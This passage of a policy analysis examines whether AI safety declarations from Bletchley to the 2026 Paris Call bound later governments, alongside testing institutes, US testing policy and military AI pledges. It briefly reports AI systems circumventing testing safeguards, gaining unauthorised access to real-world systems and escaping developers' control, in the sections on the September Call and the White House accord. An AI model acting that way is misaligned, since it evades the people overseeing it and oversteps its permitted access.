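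The New Delhi Declaration was very different in content from the Bletchley one. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists seven pillars: human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, wider sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. Governments also "took note" of a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI. At Bletchley, they had warned of catastrophic harm from misuse and from systems that escape human control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but that these subjects did not reach the official outcome.

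Companies' voluntary summit promises changed in the same way. At Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set out the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. At New Delhi, companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages.

The United States had not softened its position on international oversight either. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight and urged other countries to build on American technology. His government could sign the declaration without changing anything, so the declaration had no depth for the United States, in the terms that Downs and colleagues use.

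The American record therefore depends on which texts are counted. Of all the summit texts, the United States signed those at Bletchley and Seoul, did not sign the one at Paris, and signed again at New Delhi. Of the texts that dealt with severe risk, the last it signed was at Seoul.

### Britain declined the Paris statement for a different reason

Britain's governing party also changed, in July 2024, and Britain also declined to sign the Paris statement. But the Labour government's stated objection was in effect that the text was too weak, which was close to the opposite of Vance's. It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Many observers suspected that Britain declined simply to stay close to the United States, which the prime minister's office denied.

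A stated reason is weak evidence of a government's motives, but Labour's other conduct partly supports this one. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, although the government had introduced no bill by the time of the summit. The government kept the AI safety institute that the Conservatives had founded and, within days of the summit, renamed it to stress security.

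By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. Burnham did not sign the September Call at first, but *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. In November Britain signed the Paris Call. Three days later it issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) with Norway, which covers cooperation on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

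Britain has kept doing most of what it promised at Bletchley, through a change of governing party and then a change of Labour leader. This is poor evidence that the declaration constrained it, because Labour had wanted tighter rules for frontier AI than the Conservatives did and so had no wish to break the promise.

A list of signatories does not show that one of the two governments that refused to sign at Paris wanted less international attention to AI risk, while the other said it wanted more.

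### No government has formally left

No government, including the Trump administration, appears to have announced a withdrawal from the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul texts. The January 2026 order that took the United States out of the UN climate convention covered 66 international bodies but did not list the AI declarations. Some of the 66 were informal groups not based on a treaty, such as the Freedom Online Coalition, in which governments cooperate to defend human rights online.

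The United States had little to withdraw from, because the declarations have no organisation, budget or dues, and its name would stay on the Bletchley Declaration's list of countries whatever Trump said.

Biden's administration did formally leave the Geneva Consensus Declaration, which also had no treaty behind it, within a month of taking office, probably because many of his supporters cared about abortion and would have noticed. Trump probably had less reason to leave the Bletchley Declaration, since few American voters have heard of it and he had already satisfied those who disliked Biden's AI policy by revoking the executive order.

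Since 2025, the United States has therefore largely let its commitments on catastrophic risk lapse, although the government's testing institute survived under a new name. The United States later endorsed a text on a different subject.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the same administration launched its own nonbinding declaration, Pax Silica, which sets out aims shared among selected allies for the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Nolan describes it as an alliance to counter Chinese AI efforts by securing semiconductor supplies and advanced manufacturing. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel were already members when India joined during the New Delhi summit.

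Trump's officials use nonbinding agreements as readily as their predecessors did, but they object to the aims of the AI safety declarations and to bodies that might supervise American companies.

Pax Silica also offers its members a benefit they would miss, a better place in American supply chains. In this respect it resembles the missile export rules more than the Bletchley Declaration. India joined while it was repairing relations with Washington after a dispute over its purchases of Russian oil. Pax Silica may well survive a Democratic president, since Biden also tried to reduce dependence on China for chips and minerals and started a nonbinding minerals partnership in 2022. Its survival would therefore be weak evidence that declarations constrain states.

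Membership has not kept American allies out of safety agreements. Japan and Britain belong to Pax Silica and signed the Paris Call.

### The September 2026 Call

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). Their reasons were that capable systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and that leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace the ability to manage the risks.

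The leaders made three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
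3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a demand for binding safety measures. The testing would bind companies, but the Call itself binds nobody. It is also less of a promise than Bletchley, where governments resolved to act together, because it mostly lists what companies, governments in general and UN members ought to do. A signatory that never passed a testing law could say it had only joined an appeal.

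The Bletchley Declaration ends with a list of countries, while the Call ends with a list of people and their offices. If foreign governments attach promises to leaders, as McGillivray and Smith argue, the Call is easier for a successor to drop, because Carney's successor, for example, could fairly describe it as something Carney signed.

The President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch. Two were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and a day later Stanciuc reported 21 countries.

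The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. According to Nolan, the United States and China have roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so the governments that demanded mandatory testing had jurisdiction over only a small part of what they wanted tested. The two countries had different reasons for not signing. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States thinks global controls are unnecessary, while China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. Both governments were also preparing for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, where AI risk would be high on the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

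### The Paris Call of November 2026

Emmanuel Macron held a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November that produced a more detailed text. Stanciuc (2026) says in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that about 50 people joined by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but neither the United States nor China signed.

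Governments kept joining after the announcement. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The version in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Japanese company Sakana AI appears only in the Canadian list. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds "verification". The wording and membership could change this easily because the declaration did not need ratification.

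The Paris Call covers loss of control over AI systems and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training. Outsiders could check several of these commitments, unlike most of the Bletchley text, but none has a deadline.

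The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Two and a half years after the Seoul summit, governments still had no common thresholds for severe risk.

Unlike with the earlier declarations, companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, although the US government did not. American developers can therefore make promises directly to France or Canada even when their own administration is hostile. This works only for companies that choose to sign, and Google and Meta did not. A conflicting American law or order would also override the promises.

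The texts can now be compared by size and content:

| Text | Signatories | US | China | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Safety mentioned briefly |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | The US and selected allies | Yes | No | Not its subject |
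| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | General support for trustworthy AI |
| September Call, 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | No | No | Loss of human control; mandatory testing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 countries, plus companies | No | No | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |

Since 2024, the texts with many signatories have included little about severe risk, and those that address it have had few signatories. The Bletchley Declaration had broad support and addressed severe risk directly, but it committed its participants to little. When governments began to call for mandatory testing and verification, most of the Bletchley group did not sign, at least at first.

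### Why Carney, Merz and Jetten signed

Carney, Merz and Jetten, who lead countries that took part in Bletchley under earlier leaders, all signed the September Call. Their signatures have at least three possible explanations. The earlier declaration may have constrained them, their governments may have an interest in controlling foreign AI developers, or they may have been reacting to the incidents and warnings of 2026.

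Ten of the 28 Bletchley countries (36 percent) signed the Call at launch, compared with ten of the other 165 UN members (6 percent). The gap reflects screening, so it is weak evidence of constraint. Britain invited countries to Bletchley because they already mattered in AI or took an interest in it, and those countries would have been more likely to sign in 2026 even if the summit had never happened.

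The Nordic and Baltic states signed at a much higher rate than the Bletchley countries. Six of the eight signed at launch, though none of the eight is on the Bletchley list. Four of the six (Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Latvia) had some indirect representation there through the EU, but Norway and Iceland had none. Being a neighbour of the organisers predicted a signature better than having endorsed the Bletchley text.

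A change of leader made no obvious difference either. Among the 11 Bletchley countries with new leaders, five signed the Call (Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore). Among the 17 whose leaders had stayed, five signed (Australia, Kenya, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates). If leaders felt bound mainly by their own promises, a larger share of the second group should have signed, but the share was smaller. The groups are far too small to prove anything, but there is no sign that replacing the person who signed weakened support.

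The three leaders' earlier conduct is more informative. In June 2025 Canada's AI minister said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. In November 2025 Merz's government joined France in asking for a year's delay to the EU's rules on high-risk AI systems. The Bletchley Declaration constrained these governments only weakly, if at all, since they moved away from an emphasis on safety in 2025 and returned to it in 2026.

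The Call doesn't mention Bletchley or Seoul, though leaders who felt obliged by a promise would have had good reason to cite it. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre invited Carney by text message and that Carney answered within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." The speed of his reply also suggests that he had already made up his mind.

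Shared interest explains the membership quite well. Most of the signatories host no leading developer, so mandatory testing would fall mainly on foreign companies and give these states a say over technology they depend on. The leaders who spoke to Zeff and colleagues said the American government was reluctant to address the risks of an industry behind much of the country's stock market gains. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, reports that the Dutch government wants to limit its reliance on foreign powers. EU members would also give up very little, because the first demand goes only somewhat further than the EU's AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

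But this interest existed well before September 2026, so something else must explain why a coalition appeared then. Nolan found people at New Delhi in February who had hoped that countries outside the American and Chinese blocs would form a coalition there, and who went home disappointed. Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland had already given Europeans new reasons to doubt American partnership.

The incidents and warnings fit that gap best, and the Call itself cites them as its reason. Five days before the launch, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) carried an interview in which Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have intervened if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He was speaking a week after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the pace of development.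 The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) likewise links Jetten's push for international rules, and his support for a Dutch AI safety institute, to growing concern about security risks. Leaders may find it more flattering to cite alarm than rivalry with Washington, but the timing is evidence that doesn't depend on their accounts.

The incidents probably explain when these governments acted, and the governments' interests probably explain which of them did. It is hard to find evidence that the Bletchley Declaration constrained either. Even if it did, the constraint would be hard to detect in these three cases, because none of the three leaders is hostile to the declaration.

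The earlier summits may have helped in a smaller way, by giving the governments of 2026 some tools and vocabulary they would otherwise have had to invent. The Paris Call does not mention the Bletchley Declaration or the leaders' declaration from Seoul, but it cites the commitments that companies made at Seoul. It also gives the existing network of government testing bodies a role in making evaluations comparable. Its third demand, that states should meet when models cross capability thresholds, uses an idea that ministers had endorsed at Seoul, although developers were already using it in their own safety policies.

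Future cases will give better evidence of whether these declarations constrain new governments. Canada has no general law on frontier AI, so a Canadian requirement to test models before release would be a real change, whereas the Dutch and German governments can point to EU law. Macron's term ends in May 2027, and his successor may not want the Paris Call, which will then be six months old.

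## What happened to the AI safety institutes and their international network

Signing a declaration requires almost no spending, but a testing institute needs staff and money every year. Leaders meeting in Seoul in 2024 endorsed AI safety institutes and said they aimed to link them in a network, so any lasting effect of the declarations is most likely to be found in these bodies. The British and American institutes and the network all still existed in late 2026, though each had a new name.

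### Whether the institutes came from the declarations

The British institute began as a taskforce on the most capable models, for which Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million in April 2023, more than six months before the Bletchley summit. The government relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute during the summit. Sunak wanted both the institute and the Bletchley Declaration, so the institute's existence is no evidence that the declaration worked.

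Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, announced the American AI safety institute in London on 1 November 2023, the day governments published the Bletchley Declaration. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, traces it to the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed two days earlier. The Bletchley summit may have hurried the announcement, but Biden's order had already told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models, so the government would probably have needed a similar office anyway.

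The later institutes are more likely to have resulted from the summits. Japan opened one in February 2024, South Korea and Canada in November 2024, and France in January 2025. South Korea's president had promised his country's institute at the Seoul summit. But these governments may also have been copying Britain and the United States, or wanted a place in discussions among the people testing frontier models, so it is hard to say how many would have opened institutes without the summits.

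Canada, Japan and South Korea have all changed leaders since, and their institutes still belong to the network. Canada's is the most informative case because it was still publishing work on how to test AI systems in 2026, a year after Mark Carney's government moved away from emphasizing safety.

Britain's institute is much larger than the American one, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The American body receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Goldman reports that Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024 and the same amount in January 2026. The funding therefore stayed the same after the presidency changed hands, but Congress decided this, so it tells us little about what Donald Trump wanted.

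### New names in 2025

Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, crime, and the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its staff and its access to companies' models.

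The American change went further. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, stepped down soon after Trump's inauguration. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He didn't need Congress to agree because no statute had created the institute. The center's new job was to help industry write voluntary standards, test models for dangers to national security, assess foreign models and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

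According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, observers expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, but it kept testing models. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That work was clearly useful to an administration that wanted to beat China.

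By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This renaming is not evidence of a change in the centre's work, because the whole federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

### The network before and after its renaming

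The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul Statement of Intent and about two weeks after Trump won the election. Its founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), affirms and builds on the Seoul statement. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which held the first chair. Germany and Italy had endorsed the idea in Seoul but did not join. Kenya joined although it was not in the Seoul leaders' group.

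The network is the body most plausibly produced by the declarations, since leaders announced it in one and its founders cited that text. But the declaration may be only part of the reason it exists. Britain and the United States had already agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and a wider version of that arrangement might have followed without a leaders' statement.

Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, and the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took the role of coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* is the fullest account of the change, and it differs from the founding text on several points:

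| | Mission statement, November 2024 | Accounts since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm | Measure what advanced AI can do, so that people trust and adopt it |
| Research | Risks and capabilities | The science of measurement |
| Testing | Joint exercises and shared results from national tests, "as appropriate" | Common methods for anyone who tests a model |
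| Inclusion | Work with countries in every region and at every level of development | Tests that allow for different languages and cultures |
| Link to the declarations | Affirms the Seoul Statement of Intent | None |

The network's founding text mentioned "potential global risks" alongside enormous opportunities and qualified every plan with "as appropriate" or an equivalent, but it gave the reduction of harm as the reason for testing. A few months after the network was renamed, its members listed as an open question whether a test should rest on a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. The question is reasonable, because many useful tests measure ordinary ability, but members of a network of safety institutes would have been less likely to leave it open.

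The network's joint work since its launch includes:

- Three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The first tried out a model from Meta, the next one tested models in several languages, and the last dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.
- A list of eight areas of consensus and five open questions on evaluation, published in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
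- A first guidance document on best practice, finished for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators and covers choosing a benchmark, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability and recording what was done.
- Papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, each on one of February's open questions. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone misuse a model.

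UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will evaluate agents next. All this is real technical work, and more than the Nuclear Security Contact Group produced in its later years. But it covers how to run a test and doesn't settle what result should stop a company from releasing a model, which ministers in Seoul had hoped to decide by the Paris summit.

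The Trump administration stayed in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the July guidance builds on NIST's draft advice on benchmarks. NIST said it was taking part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, although the centre did not get that name until more than six months later.

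So a government hostile to the declarations' aims kept its seat in the network they had produced, and its officials wrote part of the common method. The network had the same ten members in July 2026 as at its launch, although four of them (Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States) had changed leaders in between. The theory of transgovernmental networks predicts this continuity, but one would also expect it if membership required almost nothing and let American officials shape everybody else's standards. Sceptics could fairly say that nobody has yet asked the United States to do anything it disliked.

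### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also agreed to support a joint scientific review of AI risks, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to advise on the first full report.

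More than 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China and the EU. US officials commented on drafts but declined to support the final text, as Bengio confirmed. The United States had again refused to endorse a new document but did not announce its withdrawal from any earlier commitment.

The International AI Safety Report continued because it depended little on Washington. Britain pays for it, runs its secretariat from the AI Security Institute, and now also coordinates the network. The two shared institutions with the best claim to come from Bletchley and Seoul therefore depend heavily on one country, a weakness the Geneva Consensus Declaration shared when Hungary ran its secretariat. Every British government so far has wanted the report and the network, so neither has yet faced a hostile one.

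### The American turn of 2026

The United States was an unusually clear test case in 2026 because its policy changed while its leader did not. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. In early May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It had signed similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under Biden in 2024, and had since renegotiated them to fit Trump's policies. The centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

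Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that same week that future models might have to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The industry objected. On 21 May, Trump refused to sign an order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. On 2 June, he signed a version that cut the limit to 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

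The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
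3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners.

Developers who refuse face no penalty, and the order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. It mentions NIST, which houses CAISI, only as one of the bodies the three agencies must consult. The order covers only cyber abilities, whereas CAISI's agreements with companies had also covered biological and chemical weapons.

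The word "voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Semafor reported in June that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government approved. This request went beyond anything signatories promised at Bletchley or Seoul, and it came from the administration that had repealed Biden's reporting rule as too burdensome.

### Whether the government silenced the centre

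On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the story and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's plans.

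Other evidence since then supports the report. CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model as recently as 1 May. The letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), dated 26 June, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. In November the Associated Press stated as fact that the centre had stopped publishing, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. Nobody has released a written instruction, but the report is very probably right.

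The order did not require this silence. It classified the testing process but provided for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". NIST also continued some public work on AI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST opened a separate platform that grades models in selected areas. But the centre stopped publishing its own findings about particular models. Four months earlier, it had joined the rest of the network in agreeing that evaluations should be transparent and repeatable. The network did not mention the change in its July account of its work.

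The government also kept details of the new system secret. The White House met its 1 August deadline for the testing framework but would not disclose what was in it, according to Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Later that month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The text was still secret in September (CBS News (2026), *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

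*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the system because the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres check the work and that the agencies keep the final decision.

Meanwhile CAISI lost most of its independence. Two directors left under Lutnick within months. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days in April and left after officials complained that nobody had told them of his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross (*US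 AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under its main terms, each company is to keep strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to judge whether they work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later.

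Trump called the accord "morally binding", a description that fits every text in the series that began at Bletchley. The accord shares their weaknesses. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had promised to, so it adds little. Each company's auditors report to its own board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten to watch over the industry, but by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. On the day he signed, he promised that the government would not limit AI development.

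The accord's emphasis on a company's controls fills a gap, since the June order deals only with what a model can do. Five of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI) had made similar voluntary promises to Biden in 2023, including outside testing of their models. Trump obtained the new promises after scrapping Biden's AI policy.

### What moved the president

The declarations are the weakest explanation for Trump's reversal. They had the same status in January 2025, when he repealed Biden's order, as in June 2026, when he signed his own, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. They could have contributed if officials alarmed by Mythos had drawn on the existing commitments, but there is little sign that officials did so. The June order cites no international text and omits biological weapons and loss of control, both of which the declarations covered. Senator Budd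 defended CAISI's research on the grounds that it kept America ahead and exposed flaws in Chinese models.

New AI capabilities would explain both the timing and the content of these moves. The May agreements, Hassett's remarks and the June order all came within about two months of Mythos, and the order deals with the ability that made Mythos famous. CIO Dive also credits Mythos with forcing the administration to reconsider. The September accord strengthens this explanation because it too came soon after an alarm, in this case reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control.

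The inherited institute shaped the first response much more than the settled policy, mostly by making that response faster. Its staff knew how to test frontier models, and it had working agreements with two of the leading developers, so it could add three more companies within weeks. If Lutnick had closed it in 2025, the government would have had to build that capacity during the scare. It might then have gone straight to the NSA, where it ended up a month later anyway. According to the Journal's sources, some officials complained that the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

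In the earlier worked example, K stood for how much a government loses by giving up a useful office. Mythos raised K sharply. The president had no attachment to the declarations, but he wanted the work the office could do. He didn't need the office itself for that, so he moved the testing, and later some of the people, to places he controlled more closely.

On this account, the declarations had very little effect. At most, they helped give the American institute foreign counterparts in 2024, which gave the Trump administration one more reason to keep it. They did not create the institute or bring Trump back to testing.

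### Renaming as survival or as loss of purpose

The institutes may have had to change their names to stay open. In early 2025 the US office was an easy target because the Biden administration had founded it and it was called a safety institute. After it was renamed as a centre for standards and innovation, it gained defenders on the right, including Budd and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that called it underfunded. OpenAI also asked for it to be strengthened. Without the new name, there probably would not have been a civilian office to sign agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

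The other reading is that a body that gives up its purpose has not meaningfully survived. CAISI took on the job of resisting regulation abroad, and the network stopped describing its aim as reducing harm. A government can point to both bodies as proof of continuity while doing little about the risks that led to their creation, much as Canada stayed in the climate convention after abandoning its Kyoto target.

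The evidence supports the first reading for Britain. Its institute dropped work on bias but kept its funding and technical staff, continued to publish, and kept severe risks central to its work. The American centre's names are a poor guide to what it did. It signed its widest set of testing agreements after losing the word "safety", and its decline began a year after that, when officials stopped its reports and took over its management. A better measure is whether the public would learn of a finding that the government disliked. Britain probably still meets that standard, but the United States has not since June 2026, at least for findings by the government's own testers.

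The network still produces methods that any member can use, including members whose governments want strict testing, and the Paris Call relies on it for that reason. But it has no power to obtain the results of American tests.

The Associated Press reports an argument that the centre's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and money through closeness to the president. That may happen while Trump is worried about AI, but the centre could lose this influence if he changes his mind or a new president takes office. A new administration could easily restore publication and outside agreements, since no law prevents it, but replacing the people who have left would take longer.

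## Military AI pledges and statements between the United States and China

The Bletchley and Seoul texts do not cover military uses of AI, which governments addressed in separate pledges starting in February 2023. The United States wrote or joined most of these pledges under Joe Biden, and China joined a few. Donald Trump then replaced Biden, while Xi Jinping stayed in power. The American record therefore shows how a new president treated inherited pledges, with China as a comparison for how far a government's position can shift under the same leader.

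### The Political Declaration on military AI

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. In an article of the same name, Steene and Jenks (2023) reprint the revised text and comment on each paragraph. Both worked for the Pentagon, and Steene helped develop the declaration, so their commentary is a better guide to what the drafters meant than to whether the text would work.

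The declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take. Senior officials should oversee the development of high-consequence systems. People who use military AI should understand its limits well enough not to trust it blindly. Each system should have a well-defined purpose and undergo rigorous testing throughout its life, and its operators should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Defence staff should be able to audit how their own systems work, though Steene and Jenks point out that this gives outsiders no right to inspect them.

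Six further commitments use "will". Under them, endorsing states will carry out the measures, publicize their endorsement, release "appropriate information" about implementation and keep meeting one another. This language is firmer than what governments used at Bletchley, although each state decides for itself what information is appropriate.

Kamala Harris, then vice president, announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Vergun reported 47 later that month in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and the number passed 50 in 2024. China and Russia never joined. The endorsers held their first plenary meeting in Maryland in March 2024 and divided the work among three groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on testing, Canada and Portugal led accountability, and Austria led oversight.

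Trump's administration has not renounced the declaration, but it does not appear to have announced another plenary or published anything about how it carries out the measures. The working groups may still be meeting privately, since Austria, Canada and Portugal don't need US permission. But the endorsers also promised to release information, so secret meetings would only partly fulfill their commitments. On the public record, the United States appears to have let its commitment lapse.

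### How the declaration compares with American rules

Most of the declaration came from existing Pentagon rules. Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, dates from 2012. The first Trump administration kept it, and the Biden administration reissued it in January 2023, three weeks before launching the declaration. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI in February 2020, under Trump. Steene and Jenks say that the declaration's measure on bias is based on one of those principles, and its measure on switching systems off closely follows another.

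| Measure in the declaration | American rule it resembles | American record since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Directive 3000.09 requires senior review before development and again before fielding, with exceptions | The directive was still in force in February 2026 |
| Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | The 2020 principle that AI should be "reliable" | The Pentagon roughly halved its central weapons-testing office in May 2025 |
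| Steps to minimise unintended bias | The 2020 principle that AI should be "equitable" | A January 2026 strategy ruled out models with ideological "tuning" |

The declaration therefore called for almost no change in US policy. The survival of Directive 3000.09 does not show that the declaration constrained anyone, because the directive is eleven years older and had already passed from Barack Obama to Trump to Biden. The cut to the testing office is more informative because it runs against the spirit of the declaration, and nobody in the government seems to have treated the declaration as a reason not to make it.

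The January 2026 strategy also required officials to write contracts that let the Pentagon use commercial AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and in response the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's actions did not breach the declaration, which bans no type of weapon and, like the contract terms, calls for compliance with existing law.

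Many states other than the United States had no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 in 2023, so they may have needed to change more to follow the declaration. Any effect it had is more likely to have occurred in those states than in the United States, but few of them have published enough to show it.

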